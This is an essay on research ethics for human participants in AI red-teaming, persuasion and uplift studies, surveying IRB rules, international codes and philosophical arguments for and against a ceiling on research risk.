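# Setting the maximum acceptable risk for people who take part in AI red-teaming and safety studies

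## What research ethics requires, and which AI studies it reaches

Developers, universities and governments test AI systems partly by running studies on people. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system produce harmful or forbidden output, such as instructions for a weapon or graphic accounts of abuse, and read what it produces. A persuasion study measures whether a system changes what participants believe, feel or do, typically by comparing their answers before and after they talk with it. A misuse study (also called an uplift study) measures how much a system helps people with a harmful task or a harmless stand-in for it. Researchers let one group use the system, give another only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compare how far each group gets.

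Participants gain little beyond a fee, and the findings mostly protect other people. Participants may come away distressed by what they read or with a false belief that outlasts the experiment, and they may be injured if a misuse study involves real laboratory work. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk researchers may put on participants for other people's benefit. They also have to decide whether there is a risk ceiling, a level of risk above which a study may not proceed, however valuable its findings and however willing its participants.

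Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades, because they also need healthy volunteers who stand to gain nothing. The hardest cases are challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy people to study a disease or test a vaccine. Most of the concepts that a reviewer of AI studies needs, and most of the law, come from medical research.

### How ethics committees judge risk

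An ethics committee must approve research on people before it starts. Americans call it an institutional review board, or IRB, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets out its duties in a regulation, *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). The core of the regulation is called the Common Rule because many federal agencies have adopted the same text. A board needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns are scientific, one whose main concerns are nonscientific, and one with no tie to the institution. Nobody with a conflicting interest in a study may help review it. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and it may send someone to watch participants give their consent. It may also invite outside specialists to advise without voting, and a hospital board that has never seen a language model evaluation would benefit from this.

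Research ethics codes put consent first. It is the opening principle of *The Nuremberg Code*, the ten rules that American judges laid down after trying Nazi doctors for their experiments on prisoners. The code requires participants to have legal capacity, to be free from force, fraud and deceit, and to know enough about the experiment's purpose, methods and hazards to make an "understanding and enlightened decision". The knowledge requirement is difficult for persuasion studies, because people who know exactly what a system will try to talk them into may react differently. Consent is necessary but not sufficient, since a committee can refuse a study that every participant would gladly join.

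Once consent is in order, the committee weighs net risk, which is the risk left after subtracting any direct benefit the study's procedures offer the participant, such as treatment for an illness. Payment does not count as a benefit, because otherwise a sponsor could make any danger acceptable by raising the fee. According to *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks*, a doctor in ordinary medical care should not offer an intervention with any net risk, but net risks in research can be acceptable if they are low enough.

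David Wendler and Franklin Miller, two bioethicists, turned this idea into a procedure in 2007 and called it the net risks test. Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues (2012), in *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees*, set out its steps, which come to this:

1. Reduce the risks of every procedure in the study.
2. Take each procedure separately and ask whether its potential clinical benefit to the participant makes up for its risks and burdens. If it does, the procedure passes.
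3. If it does not, ask whether the net risk is low enough, and whether the procedure's social value justifies it.
4. Add up the net risks of all the procedures and check that the total is not excessive.

A later version by Annette Rid and Wendler begins with a check that the study has sound methods and at least minimal social value. A study too badly designed to produce any knowledge cannot justify even a small risk.

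The second step takes up much of the work in a drug trial but is usually quick in an AI study. In a persuasion study, for example, participants fill in a questionnaire, talk with the system and answer a follow-up survey. None of these treats anything, so all the risk is net risk. Some conversations may help participants, for instance when a chatbot is meant to relieve depression. But *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), requires credible evidence from earlier studies before researchers can claim a prospect of clinical benefit.

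The third step of Wendler and Miller's test sets two conditions that are easy to confuse. The net risk must be justified by the value of the research, which is the requirement of proportionality. The risk must also be "sufficiently low", however valuable the research is. A risk ceiling is one way to define "sufficiently low", but the test doesn't give a figure for it.

Charles Weijer and Paul Miller had already proposed a rival to the net risks test, called component analysis. It separates procedures with a therapeutic purpose from those without one, applies a different standard to each, and doesn't allow the benefits of one component to justify the risks of another. The dispute between the two camps led to a reply titled *Refuting the Net Risks Test* (2007). Most of that dispute doesn't apply to AI studies, because they seldom involve therapy, but one difference still matters. As Bernabe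 and colleagues describe component analysis, it permits a non-therapeutic procedure on ordinary consenting adults if researchers have minimised its risks, designed the study soundly and kept the risks reasonable in relation to the knowledge to be gained. It doesn't separately require that the risk be low in itself, so the net risks test is a better starting point for a committee that wants a ceiling on risk.

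Bernabe and colleagues criticize both methods, and their criticism matters more for AI studies than the older dispute does. They think each method mixes up four tasks: identifying what could go wrong and how likely it is, comparing that with some criterion, choosing safeguards, and deciding. They would leave the first task mainly to the sponsor and its experts, and have the committee make the comparison, judge the proposed safeguards and make the decision. That division makes sense when a committee has no experience of, say, month-long conversations with a companion chatbot. The committee should ask the researchers for an account of the evidence and then test that account, instead of guessing at the risks.

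#### Minimal risk

Studies that pose no more than minimal risk may qualify for a quicker review and, in some countries, for a waiver of consent. HHS defines minimal risk as harm or discomfort whose probability and magnitude are "not greater in and of themselves than those ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in routine physical or psychological examinations.

Minimal risk is only a threshold for lighter rules, and it does not limit how much risk a volunteer may accept. Nord‐Bronzyk, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)*, give the risk of dying in an ordinary car ride, up to about 1 in 300,000, as one benchmark for minimal risk. They reject it as a maximum for challenge trials in consenting adults because it would be far too restrictive.

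The HHS definition of minimal risk compares a study's risks with those of daily life, but doesn't specify whose. When HHS issued the definition in 1981, it explained in the preamble that it meant the daily lives of the people in the study, but it left those words out of the rule. On that reading, researchers could expose people from dangerous neighbourhoods to more danger and still call the risk minimal. The National Research Council's *Determining Minimal Risk in Social and Behavioral Research* (2014) reports a consensus against this reading and recommends using the daily lives of healthy people in safe surroundings as the standard. CIOMS takes the same position. By the same reasoning, a company that recruits former content moderators for red-teaming cannot argue that violent material poses minimal risk to them because they see it every day. The Council also proposed a definition that explicitly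 named the general population, but HHS kept the old wording when it revised the rule in 2017.

#### Minimising risk and keeping it in proportion

On both sides of that line, researchers must reduce risks as far as sound science allows, and the remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to what the study may find. CIOMS lists several ways to reduce risk: monitoring, setting clear criteria for stopping, protecting confidential data, dropping procedures that add no information, and excluding people who are much more likely than others to be harmed. It wants committees to assess each procedure before judging the whole study, partly because an overall impression can hide a pointless step, and partly because many small risks can add up to a large one.

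Ethics committees can also be too cautious. The National Research Council found that many boards consider how bad a harm would be but neglect how likely it is. It uses legal scholar Michelle Meyer's term "eggshell participant" for the most fragile person anyone can imagine, whom a board then treats as typical. Besides delaying research, boards have damaged its validity by demanding changes to guard against remote risks. If a safety study can no longer produce valid results, it exposes its participants to risk for no purpose.

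### Maximum risk in the codes

*The Nuremberg Code*, the oldest of the codes, comes closest to a flat prohibition. In principle 5, the judges ruled out any experiment with "an a priori reason to believe that death or disabling injury will occur", except "perhaps" one in which the physicians running it are also its subjects. The nearest counterpart in AI testing is a researcher who red-teams her own model, rather than a contractor she hires to do it.

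Principle 5 limits individual risk less than it seems to, because taken literally it concerns whether anybody will die, and that depends on how many people enrol as well as on the risk to each. Suppose each participant's risk of death is 1 in 10,000. In a study of 50 people, the chance of any death is about 0.5%, so there is no reason to believe one will occur. In a study of 30,000 people, the expected number of deaths is three, and the chance of at least one is about 95%. Challenge trials are small, so the ambiguity has rarely mattered there, but an online persuasion study can enrol tens of thousands of people. The judges did not distinguish between a ceiling on the risk to each participant and a limit on expected deaths in the whole study.

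Principle 6 is a proportionality rule under which the risk should never exceed what the humanitarian importance of the problem warrants. On its own, it would let the permitted risk rise without limit as the problem became more important.

The Common Rule sets no maximum risk for consenting adults. It requires the board to find that risks are "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits", if there are any, and to the importance of the knowledge expected (quoted in full in Michigan State University's *Risk Benefit Ratio*). It also tells boards to leave out the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge, which matters for misuse studies. The university's manual also quotes the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles behind the American rules. The report says that brutal or inhumane treatment is never justified and that committees should be "extraordinarily insistent"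 on a justification where there is a significant risk of serious impairment. The manual, last revised in December 2025, goes a step beyond the regulation and tells the university's board that there should be a limit to the risks society asks individuals to accept for others. It also warns against overprotection, and leaves the board to decide where the limit is.

Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, observe that most regulations set no limit on the net risks that consenting adults may take, but most review committees still treat some risks as too high. Committees then tend to rely on intuition, which Segal and Wendler distrust because intuitions about risk vary widely and people tend to rate unfamiliar activities as more dangerous than familiar ones. This bias could affect reviews of experiments with new AI models, which are among the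 least familiar studies that ethics boards see.

Among the international codes, the CIOMS guidelines are the most explicit that some risks cannot be justified, even when the research has great value and competent adults freely agree to take part. For example, they rule out deliberately infecting healthy people with anthrax or Ebola, even if doing so led to an effective vaccine, because the risk of death is very high and effective treatments are lacking. Researchers and committees must make sure that a study does not exceed "an upper limit of risks", but the guidelines do not specify that limit, and they state that no formula can express the right balance of risk and benefit. Committees must therefore use their own judgment for risks that fall between those of Ebola infection and those of a car ride.

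During the COVID-19 pandemic, a World Health Organization (WHO) working group published *Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of COVID-19 human challenge studies*, which called for especially high standards in challenge trials where healthy participants face relatively high risks or where much about the infection is uncertain. This requirement increases scrutiny as risk rises but sets no upper limit on risk. In 2025, WHO published *Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of controlled human infection studies*, guidance for public health emergencies. CIDRAP's *Standard Operating Procedures*, from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, lists the seven criteria. They include a rigorous assessment that expected benefits outweigh risks, a choice of participants that limits risk, and independent review, but no numerical maximum.

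The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, rests on a different idea, that the participant's interests come before those of science and society. The Declaration has contained some version of this principle since 1975. The 2024 revision keeps it, along with the requirement that the importance of a study's objective outweigh the risks and burdens to participants. Read literally, the principle would forbid every study without direct benefit to participants, since such a study exposes them to risk only for the good of others, yet the same codes permit these studies. *Taking the principle of the primacy of the human being seriously* (Różyńska, 2021) discusses two critics, Gert Helgesson and Stefan Eriksson, who concluded that the principle is "a vacuous figure of speech" and should be dropped. Różyńska thinks it has several functions, including protecting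 participants from unacceptable risks and from being used as mere instruments. If she is right, the Declaration gives a reason to set a maximum risk but doesn't help decide what that maximum should be.

Research ethics codes set strict risk limits for people who cannot consent but almost none for people who can. For young children, or adults with severe dementia, CIOMS generally limits procedures without direct benefit to minimal risk. A committee may allow a "minor increase" above that only if the research has compelling value and researchers cannot get the data from other people or in a safer way. CIOMS doesn't define this increase precisely, requiring only that it be a fraction above the threshold and acceptable to a reasonable person. American rules for research on children follow a similar pattern. Researchers who want to study how a companion chatbot affects 13-year-olds would therefore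 face strict limits, but almost none if they studied adults instead. Segal and Wendler infer that if these limits are meant to give extra protection to people who cannot consent, the limit for people who can must be significantly higher.

### Which AI tests come under the rules

These rules often do not apply to AI tests. The Declaration of Helsinki covers medical research, and the CIOMS guidelines cover health-related research. A study of political persuasion is neither, though its reviewers may borrow from both documents. In the United States, the legal requirements depend on who funds the study, what it is for, whom the data are about, and how mild the procedures are.

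The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. This includes a study by a university team with a federal grant, or by a government body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Department of Commerce. It does not cover a company that tests its own model with its own money, however dangerous the test. Other law may still apply, because HHS expressly leaves in place any state, local or foreign rules that give participants more protection. Many universities also send all research on people to their ethics boards, whoever funds it, and many journals ask for evidence of ethics review before they publish, but neither practice gives a company a reason to seek approval if it works alone and does not publish the test.

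Some government work also falls outside the research rules, because HHS does not count as research any operational activities that an agency authorises in support of intelligence, homeland security, defence or other national security missions. Each agency decides which of its activities qualify. A trial of whether a model helps novices to plan an attack could plausibly be excluded in this way, although its participants would run the same risks as in a university laboratory.

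Whether a study counts as research also depends on its purpose. The American definition of research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A week of red-teaming probably doesn't meet this definition if its only aim is to patch one product before release, but it does if it was planned from the start as a comparison of attack methods for publication. Plenty of industrial safety work has both aims. It still counts as research, because an activity that meets the definition qualifies even when it belongs to a programme with some other purpose.

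The study must also involve a human subject, and this is where red-teaming differs from the other two kinds of study. A human subject is a living individual "about whom" an investigator obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. In a persuasion study the data are about people, since the aim is to see whether their beliefs changed. In a misuse study they are about how far people got with the task. In red-teaming the data are often about the model alone. A tester who spends eight hours coaxing it into describing torture is then, on paper, closer to a laboratory technician than to a participant. If the researchers also record how distressed she is, or compare how testers of different backgrounds approach the work, they are collecting information about her and the definition fits. Oddly, this makes a tester more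 likely to have a committee looking after her welfare when the researchers are studying it.

#### The exemption for benign interventions

A study can meet all these tests and still be exempt from full review. HHS exempts research on "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree to them beforehand, when researchers collect the data through recordings or spoken, written or typed responses. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It must also be unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect, and the investigator must have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The regulation's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles under various noise conditions, and deciding how to split a small sum of cash.

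One of three further conditions must hold: the researchers record the data so that nobody can readily identify the participants; disclosing participants' answers would not put them at risk of legal liability or of damage to their finances, job prospects, education or reputation; or an IRB carries out a limited review. The limited review covers privacy and confidentiality but not the risks of the intervention itself.

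SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), from the committee that advises HHS on research with people, explains the exemption on the grounds that the risk of harm is low, participants have agreed in advance, and review would add little. This reasoning suits much AI research. A ten-minute chat with a model about a local tax, followed by a few questions, closely resembles the regulation's own examples. A study in which people spend several weeks with a chatbot built to foster attachment fails because it is not brief, and researchers usually want to know whether the effects last. Red-teaming for graphic content almost always fails because it sets out to produce offensive material. A misuse study at a laboratory bench fails because handling chemicals or cultures is more than giving a response, though a version in which participants only write out a plan might qualify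 if the subject matter is harmless.

If researchers mislead participants about the nature or purpose of a study, the exemption applies only if participants agreed in advance to being misled or kept unaware. A persuasion study that presents a machine as a human can therefore qualify if the consent form warns that the researchers will hide or misstate something. An experiment on unsuspecting users of a public forum cannot qualify, because they have not agreed to be deceived. The exemption does not cover research on children, and it covers research on prisoners only when a study aimed at a broader population happens to include a few.

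#### Companies and their testers

A developer outside the federal rules can still pay for an ethics review. Commercial ethics committees, which charge a fee and belong to no university or hospital, routinely review studies for drug companies. The Common Rule allows review by boards that the research institution does not run, and where the rule applies, the two organisations must document who is responsible for what. A company that hires such a board voluntarily can still decline to submit its riskiest study, or go ahead after a refusal, unless a contract, a funder or some other law makes the board's decision binding. A committee that depends on clients for its income also has a reason to approve their studies, and barring individual members with conflicts of interest does not remove that reason.

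Many testers are employees, and the relevant law for them is often workplace law. Under the general duty in American occupational safety law, an employer must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. That duty covers a bench accident in a misuse study well enough, but it is poorly suited to the distress of reading abusive text for months. It also doesn't require an independent committee to approve the work beforehand, or anyone to weigh the worker's risk against the value of the findings. Under the CIOMS guidelines, sponsors should assess and minimise the risks to research staff, explain those risks to them, and compensate anyone who is harmed, but the guidelines are for health research and an AI developer is free to ignore them. Independent contractors have even less protection, because the employer's duty is owed to employees.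 A freelance red-teamer testing a privately funded model may have neither an ethics committee nor a legal employer, in which case the only limit on her risk is whatever the company has chosen to write into the contract.

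## Whether there should be a ceiling at all, and on what grounds

If the rules set no maximum risk, a committee can adopt its own ceiling and refuse any study above it, or it can rely on proportionality alone and allow more risk as the value of the findings rises. The choice usually makes no difference. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues cite a review of 276 challenge trials, run between 1980 and 2021 with more than 15,000 participants, that found 24 serious adverse events and no deaths or permanent damage. The two policies differ only when a study is very dangerous and its sponsor can also present it as very valuable. This matters in AI because a developer who says its tests could help prevent a catastrophe is claiming a benefit large enough to outweigh almost any risk to a few dozen testers.

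Official guidance has been inconsistent on whether to set a ceiling on risk. According to Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues, WHO guidance from 2021 ruled out studies posing "serious or irreversible harm" whatever their benefits, while a later WHO draft for emergencies set no threshold. *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies*, an analysis of the ethics of infecting volunteers with the COVID-19 virus, found no consensus in research ethics guidance and disagreement among commentators about whether there should be a ceiling.

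### The case against a ceiling

In *'Risky Research' Redux* (2021), the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that there should be no absolute upper limit on risk, as long as the risk is proportionate to the study's social value. He reasons that public policy should promote the overall good and respect people's choices about their own lives. These aims sometimes conflict, but letting an informed adult join a study whose social value outweighs its risks serves both.

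Quigley (2024), in *Why Restrict Medical Effective Altruism?*, reaches a similar view by asking who bears the burden of proof. We usually restrict people's freedom because they would harm someone else, because they have not really chosen the harm they would do to themselves (soft paternalism), or because that harm is too great even though their choice is fully voluntary (hard paternalism). Quigley argues that none of these reasons applies to proportionate research on consenting adults. It harms nobody else, and informed consent ensures that the choice is real. Hard paternalism normally concerns people who take large risks for little benefit, such as a novice who insists on skydiving alone, and a study that passes a proportionality test does not fit that description.

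Quigley assumes that nobody but the volunteer gets hurt, which a misuse study with real pathogens could not guarantee. The volunteer also needs someone else to infect her or give her the disturbing material, and declining to do that is different from stopping her. Quigley accepts this distinction but replies that when a study would benefit the public, a researcher who refuses to run it to protect the volunteer must be acting paternalistically. This reply assumes that researchers have no duties of their own about what they do to other people.

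Nir Eyal, a bioethicist at Rutgers University, argues in *Is There an Ethical Upper Limit on Risks to Study Participants?* (2020) that no risk is too great if the study is valuable enough. As Quigley reconstructs the argument, it depends on rejecting moral absolutism, the view that some rules hold whatever the consequences. Few moral philosophers are absolutists. If no rule is absolute, a ceiling on research risk could justifiably be exceeded in an emergency where a single dangerous study would save an enormous number of lives.

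That seems right, but as Quigley notes, the argument applies only when the stakes are extreme, so it has little bearing on ordinary studies. Even a rule with conceivable exceptions can be one that a committee should not break on its own authority. Quigley worries that emergency exceptions give too much power to leaders who are under pressure to act. A company racing to release a model is also under pressure, and it would be the one telling the committee that there was an emergency.

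Eyal's other arguments apply to more studies. In *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics*, he points out that nobody holds ethics committees to account for being too cautious, although delaying a treatment can kill far more people than the study would have put at risk. He also thinks committees should consider the expected harm across a whole study as well as the risk to each participant. The 30,000-person study described earlier, with a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for each participant, would have three expected deaths. Suppose a challenge trial could answer the same question with 100 people, each facing a 1 in 5,000 risk, for a total of 0.02 expected deaths. A ceiling between those two individual risks would forbid the challenge trial and permit the larger study, which has 150 times as many expected deaths. A committee that looks only at individual risk may therefore push researchers towards larger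 studies that do more harm, though this doesn't show that ceilings are wrong.

David Shaw's *The right to participate in high-risk research*, published in the *Lancet*, argues from liberty rather than benefit. Segal and Wendler cite him for the libertarian view that forbidding competent adults to take certain risks violates their right to decide what happens to their bodies. But Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues observe that a strict opponent of paternalism should also reject proportionality tests, since a committee that turns down a study to protect volunteers from disproportionate risk overrules their judgment too. Shaw's right therefore supports neither a ceiling nor a proportionality test. It would also be an unusual right because, unlike climbing a cliff, taking part in research requires a whole team's help. Joanna Różyńska makes a similar objection to Shaw, arguing that the supposed right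 overlooks the fact that research is a collaborative practice with a social mission.

Robert Steel rejects any ceiling meant to save participants from a poor choice, but he attaches a condition. In a passage that Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues quote, he says that even a study with a terrible risk profile can treat its participants acceptably if its goals and its way of selecting them are "sufficiently sensitive to the values of those who enrol". A dangerous HIV study might meet that condition if it enrols people who have lost friends to HIV and badly want a cure. A contractor hired by the hour through an agency to read abusive text has shown only that she wants the fee. On Steel's view, a company that recruits through an online labour market therefore has a weak case for running a high-risk study, even if everyone has signed the consent form.

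### Caution without a limit

In *Limits to research risks* (2009), Franklin Miller, co-author of the net risks test, and Steven Joffe, a paediatric oncologist, argue against any limit fixed in advance. They find it hard to see how a maximum probability of death, set regardless of what a study might discover, could avoid being arbitrary. They do urge caution, mainly because the benefits of research are so uncertain. Later writers nonetheless tend to count them among the defenders of a ceiling. Segal and Wendler cite them for the view that some risks are too high to permit even when adults consent, and Różyńska lists them as allies.

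Miller and Joffe reach their conclusion through a thought experiment. Surgeons remove kidneys and parts of lungs and livers from healthy living donors, at a risk of death that Miller and Joffe put at roughly 0.03% to 0.5%. In the thought experiment, researchers want to remove the same organs from volunteers, study how to keep the organs viable outside the body, and then throw them away. The operation and its risks are the same, yet a committee would hesitate to approve the study.

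Miller and Joffe consider several explanations. One is that a transplant has an identifiable recipient, but rescuing a known person isn't necessarily more important than producing knowledge that could save many unknown ones. Another is that donors often know the recipient, but doctors increasingly accept donations to strangers. The remaining difference is confidence in the result. A donated kidney will very probably help someone a great deal, whereas nobody knows what an experiment will find, whether the finding will lead to anything, or how much one participant will have contributed to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* similarly observes that ethical concern grows as the path from risk to benefit becomes longer and more tenuous. *Towards identifying an upper limit of risk* (Paquette and Shah, 2020) defends a ceiling, but also warns that the dangerous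 activities people compare with research have more certain benefits and bring more social esteem to those who take the risks.

This kind of uncertainty lowers the expected benefit, so proportionality already accounts for it. It makes high-risk studies hard to justify but doesn't rule them out, and Miller and Joffe accept that consequence. Their example is Walter Reed's yellow fever research in Cuba around 1900. The disease killed an estimated 10–60% of those who caught it, and doctors could offer only supportive care. Reed's team exposed volunteers to the mosquitoes they suspected of carrying it and injected others with patients' blood. Several of the 33 volunteers fell ill, and one investigator who had experimented on himself died. Miller and Joffe think risks like these might be acceptable even today in a public health emergency.

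AI studies vary widely in how quickly and reliably their results benefit anyone. When a red-teamer finds a prompt that makes a model describe how to build a weapon, engineers may be able to block it within days. A persuasion study that measures a small shift in opinion may help nobody until further studies confirm it and somebody changes a product or a law. If a company is free to shelve any result it dislikes, a committee should discount the expected benefit heavily, even if the science is good.

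### Paternalism and the weaker party

The bioethicist David Resnik defends a ceiling, proposing a 1% limit on the chance of serious harm. He justifies it largely as soft paternalism, arguing that healthy volunteers usually don't fully understand the risks they are taking. He makes an exception for researchers who experiment on themselves. This suggests a rationale for the similar exception in the Nuremberg Code, namely that these researchers understand the risks. He also argues that limits protect institutions and the scientific community from harm.

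Quigley responds that if participants understand a study poorly, the consent process should be improved. Researchers can explain the study more thoroughly, and some way of obtaining consent must be good enough unless we assume that nobody ever truly chooses to be altruistic. When the risks themselves are unknown, researchers can say so, and people can knowingly accept the uncertainty, as the first astronauts did. Quigley suspects that people who object to the uncertainty actually object to how bad the harm might be.

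This reply is good where somebody has the missing information and can pass it on. It is weaker where people misjudge a risk even after hearing all the facts. A tester could pass a comprehension test by correctly repeating that some people develop lasting distress after weeks of reading about child abuse, and still feel sure that she won't be one of them.

Jansen and Wall, in *Reconsidering paternalism in clinical research* (2018), go further and defend hard paternalism, arguing that research rules may protect people from imprudent decisions as well as uninformed ones. They base this on an argument from fairness, which they think is not defeated by an alleged right to take part in trials or by the complaint that such protection is insulting. But they defend a restriction on the balance of risk and benefit, and a committee could accept that without accepting a ceiling on risk.

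In 2021, Różyńska left open which duties justify a maximum risk for consenting adults and who should set it. In *A few remarks on limits of research risks and research payments* (2022), she argued that participants need a ceiling because they are always the weaker party. Researchers and sponsors hold the information about the study and its risks. They also control how the study is designed and conducted, and therefore much of the danger. The two sides also differ in social and economic position. Under these conditions, she argues, participants' consent does not reliably protect them from excessive risk.

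All three inequalities can be severe in an AI company. The developer knows what an unreleased model tends to produce and what happened to earlier testers, and may have bound them to secrecy. It can change the model during a study. Its contractors may depend on it for next month's work.

An independent committee depends on the sponsor for much of what it knows, particularly about the value of the findings. This is a problem for the argument that proportionality alone is enough because the committee already makes up for the participant's weakness. If proportionality is the only limit, a sponsor who exaggerates the benefits can get the committee to allow more risk. A ceiling stays the same however large the promised benefits are, so exaggerating them can't justify a risk above it, although a sponsor could still get a dangerous study approved by understating the risks.

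Różyńska proposes that a committee look for the limit in three phases, but gives no figure. The committee first does the usual ethical check that the risks are necessary, minimised and proportionate. Then, usually with a lawyer's help, it finds out whether local law lets a competent person validly consent to that much danger. Finally, it asks representatives of the people the study would recruit, and of those it might benefit, whether the risks are reasonable for the expected benefits, whether they are too high in themselves, and whether a sensible person could choose to take them. For a red-teaming study, former testers would be obvious people to ask.

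### Public trust

Defenders of a ceiling also say that a death in a study could turn the public against research. Miller and Joffe cite the deaths of Jesse Gelsinger in a gene therapy trial and Ellen Roche in an asthma experiment, as well as the severe immune reactions of several healthy volunteers in Britain to a new drug. People reacted angrily, although in at least the last two cases nobody had expected the study to be especially dangerous. Miller and Joffe argue that researchers would be foolish to ignore the public's sense of acceptable risk, though they do not claim that it is correct.

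Eyal (2022), in *Research ethics and public trust in vaccines*, attacks the argument as critics applied it to COVID-19 challenge trials. Critics who said the trials would damage trust because they were unethical were assuming what they had to prove. Those who said the public would mistake ethical trials for unethical ones were predicting public opinion, and they offered almost no evidence. The existing evidence suggested that the public supported the trials. In a survey of 5,920 people in eight countries and territories, 75% preferred that scientists run challenge trials, and more than 40,000 people volunteered for a few dozen places in a British study. Eyal adds that few members of the public have heard of Gelsinger, and that regulators, not the public, halted gene therapy research after his death. When the public does misunderstand an ethical study, he thinks researchers should first try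 to explain it or redesign it.

The evidence mostly supports Eyal, but he is an unpaid advisory board member of 1Day Sooner, a non-profit that promotes challenge trials, and he concedes that a terrible accident might change people's minds. The survey was also about vaccines in a pandemic, so it doesn't show how people would react if a chatbot company's paid tester killed herself. In *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics*, Eyal accepts that a utilitarian might exclude a willing volunteer from an important study because her injury could damage public trust.

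Segal and Wendler raise a different and more damaging objection, which is that public trust suffers only if the public finds out. If trust were the reason for limiting risk, the same dangerous study would become acceptable when researchers ran it in private, or while a war or a pandemic distracted the public. That can't be right, since the participants would be in just as much danger. This problem is especially serious for AI companies, because they can test their models under confidentiality agreements. A company could satisfy the trust argument by keeping a dangerous study secret instead of making it safer.

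### What researchers may do to other people

Arguments about paternalism concern what a volunteer may choose, but the researcher also has to justify her part in exposing the volunteer to risk. *Solidarity and the ethics of exposing others to risk in medical research* argues that respect for autonomy alone cannot justify it. If it could, the ban on undue influence and the requirement of ethical oversight would not be central to research ethics. Few committees would give those up, though a libertarian may be willing to.

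The researcher's duty is harder to define. Some commentators say researchers have a fiduciary duty to participants, like a doctor's duty to put the patient's interests first. Miller and Joffe disagree, because a researcher follows a protocol for the benefit of other people, much as a surgeon does when removing a donor's kidney. They seem to be right. Like the primacy principle read literally, a strict fiduciary duty would forbid every study without direct benefit to participants, so a committee can't use it to decide which of those studies are too dangerous.

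*Risk, Double Effect, and the Social Benefit Requirement* relies on the distinction between intended and merely foreseen harm. When a study has social value, participants can join for a purpose other than money, and researchers foresee the risks without intending them. Inviting people to take part for pay in a study with no social value wrongly treats them as mere means. This gives a committee a firm reason to reject worthless studies but doesn't set a ceiling on risk for valuable ones. The distinction also raises a problem specific to persuasion research, because researchers who test whether a model can make people believe something false are trying to produce that belief and can hardly call it a side effect.

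### Limits within consent

Segal and Wendler want a reason for a ceiling that would hold even if nobody outside the study knew about it. They begin with an imaginary study that exposes ten competent adults to a 50% risk of death each, for a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a slightly better treatment for a common illness. On average, five participants would die. To outweigh those deaths, a successful result would have to be worth more than 50,000 lives, and even a slight improvement could be worth that much if enough patients benefited. The study could therefore pass a proportionality test, but Segal and Wendler think it would still be wrong, mainly because of what it does to the ten participants.

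Segal and Wendler's explanation starts from what consent does. You normally have a right that other people stay out of your house, and when you invite someone in, you waive that right and make it permissible for her to enter. Philosophers call this ability to change what others may do a normative power. The power has limits, and you cannot make it permissible for someone to enslave you, or to play Russian roulette with a gun to your head, by agreeing to it. Segal and Wendler think that the power of consent doesn't extend to these cases, rather than that consent succeeds and is then outweighed by some other consideration, such as public order.

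They give two accounts of where it stops. The Interest Principle goes like this:

1. People have the power of consent because it is good for them to control how others treat them. Without it, nobody could hold a dinner party, or else anyone could walk in.
2. An unlimited power would let people make disastrous mistakes, because everyone sometimes reasons badly about what is good for them.
3. People would rarely gain anything from being able to license extreme harms.
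4. They are therefore better off with a limited power, and consent cannot make an act permissible if people are better off without the power to permit acts of that kind.

A 50% risk of death for the benefit of others falls outside the limit. The principle applies to kinds of act and does not require each decision to be good for the person who makes it. If it did, nobody could consent to even a minimal risk for other people's benefit, or to an ordinary bad bargain, and each person's power to consent would depend on how well they reasoned.

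The Respect Principle is meant for those who think the power to consent comes from autonomy rather than interests. It holds that consent cannot permit a harm if treating someone as able to permit it would itself be disrespectful. Respecting someone includes respecting her choices, but also taking seriously her interest in staying alive and unharmed, so torturing a person fails to respect her even if she has agreed to it. Segal and Wendler admit that it may be disrespectful to stop skydivers and rock climbers, who find great meaning in dangerous activities that nothing safer could replace. They say research is usually different, because people who want to help others can find many less dangerous ways to do so.

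Opponents of a ceiling have answers to both principles. Quigley finds it bizarre to let people risk their lives for a thrill but forbid the same risk for a good cause. Steel could say that if it is respectful to expose a few unusual volunteers to high risks, researchers should recruit only those few. Segal and Wendler reply that abolishing limits for the sake of these volunteers would disrespect many other participants. Their reply is persuasive when a committee can't reliably tell the two groups apart.

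A deeper difficulty is how they describe the act a participant consents to. They allow that people might have the power to consent to being killed when they are terminally ill and suffering, but not when they are healthy. For research, they consider only the size of the net risk. Yet someone might have little interest in being able to accept a 5% risk of death for a better cold remedy, and a strong interest in being able to accept it to stop a plague that threatens her children. If the purpose counts, the limit rises with the value of the study, and the ceiling starts to look like proportionality again. The best defence is probably their own point about fallibility. People are bad at judging whether a cause is worth dying for, particularly when the sponsor describes it, and a limit that rises with the sponsor's claims would not protect them from that mistake.

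Segal and Wendler say that moral theory alone isn't enough to determine whether the limit on the risk of death should be 1 in 8,000 or 1 in 10,000, and they leave this to the judgment of reasonable, informed people. When they apply their principles to research kidney biopsies, they approve the risk partly because it is similar to the risk of donating a kidney. They had earlier complained that such comparisons never explain why the accepted activity is acceptable. Their theory is meant to explain this, but a committee still needs the comparison to set the limit.

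### What each ground asks of an AI company

Suppose a developer wants contractors to spend several weeks testing an unreleased model under confidentiality agreements, at some risk of lasting psychological harm. A committee that relies on proportionality alone has to examine the company's claims about benefit. It should ask what the company will do with a bad result, and whether it has promised in writing to fix the fault or delay the release. Without such a promise, the testing may not bring the benefit that was meant to justify the risk.

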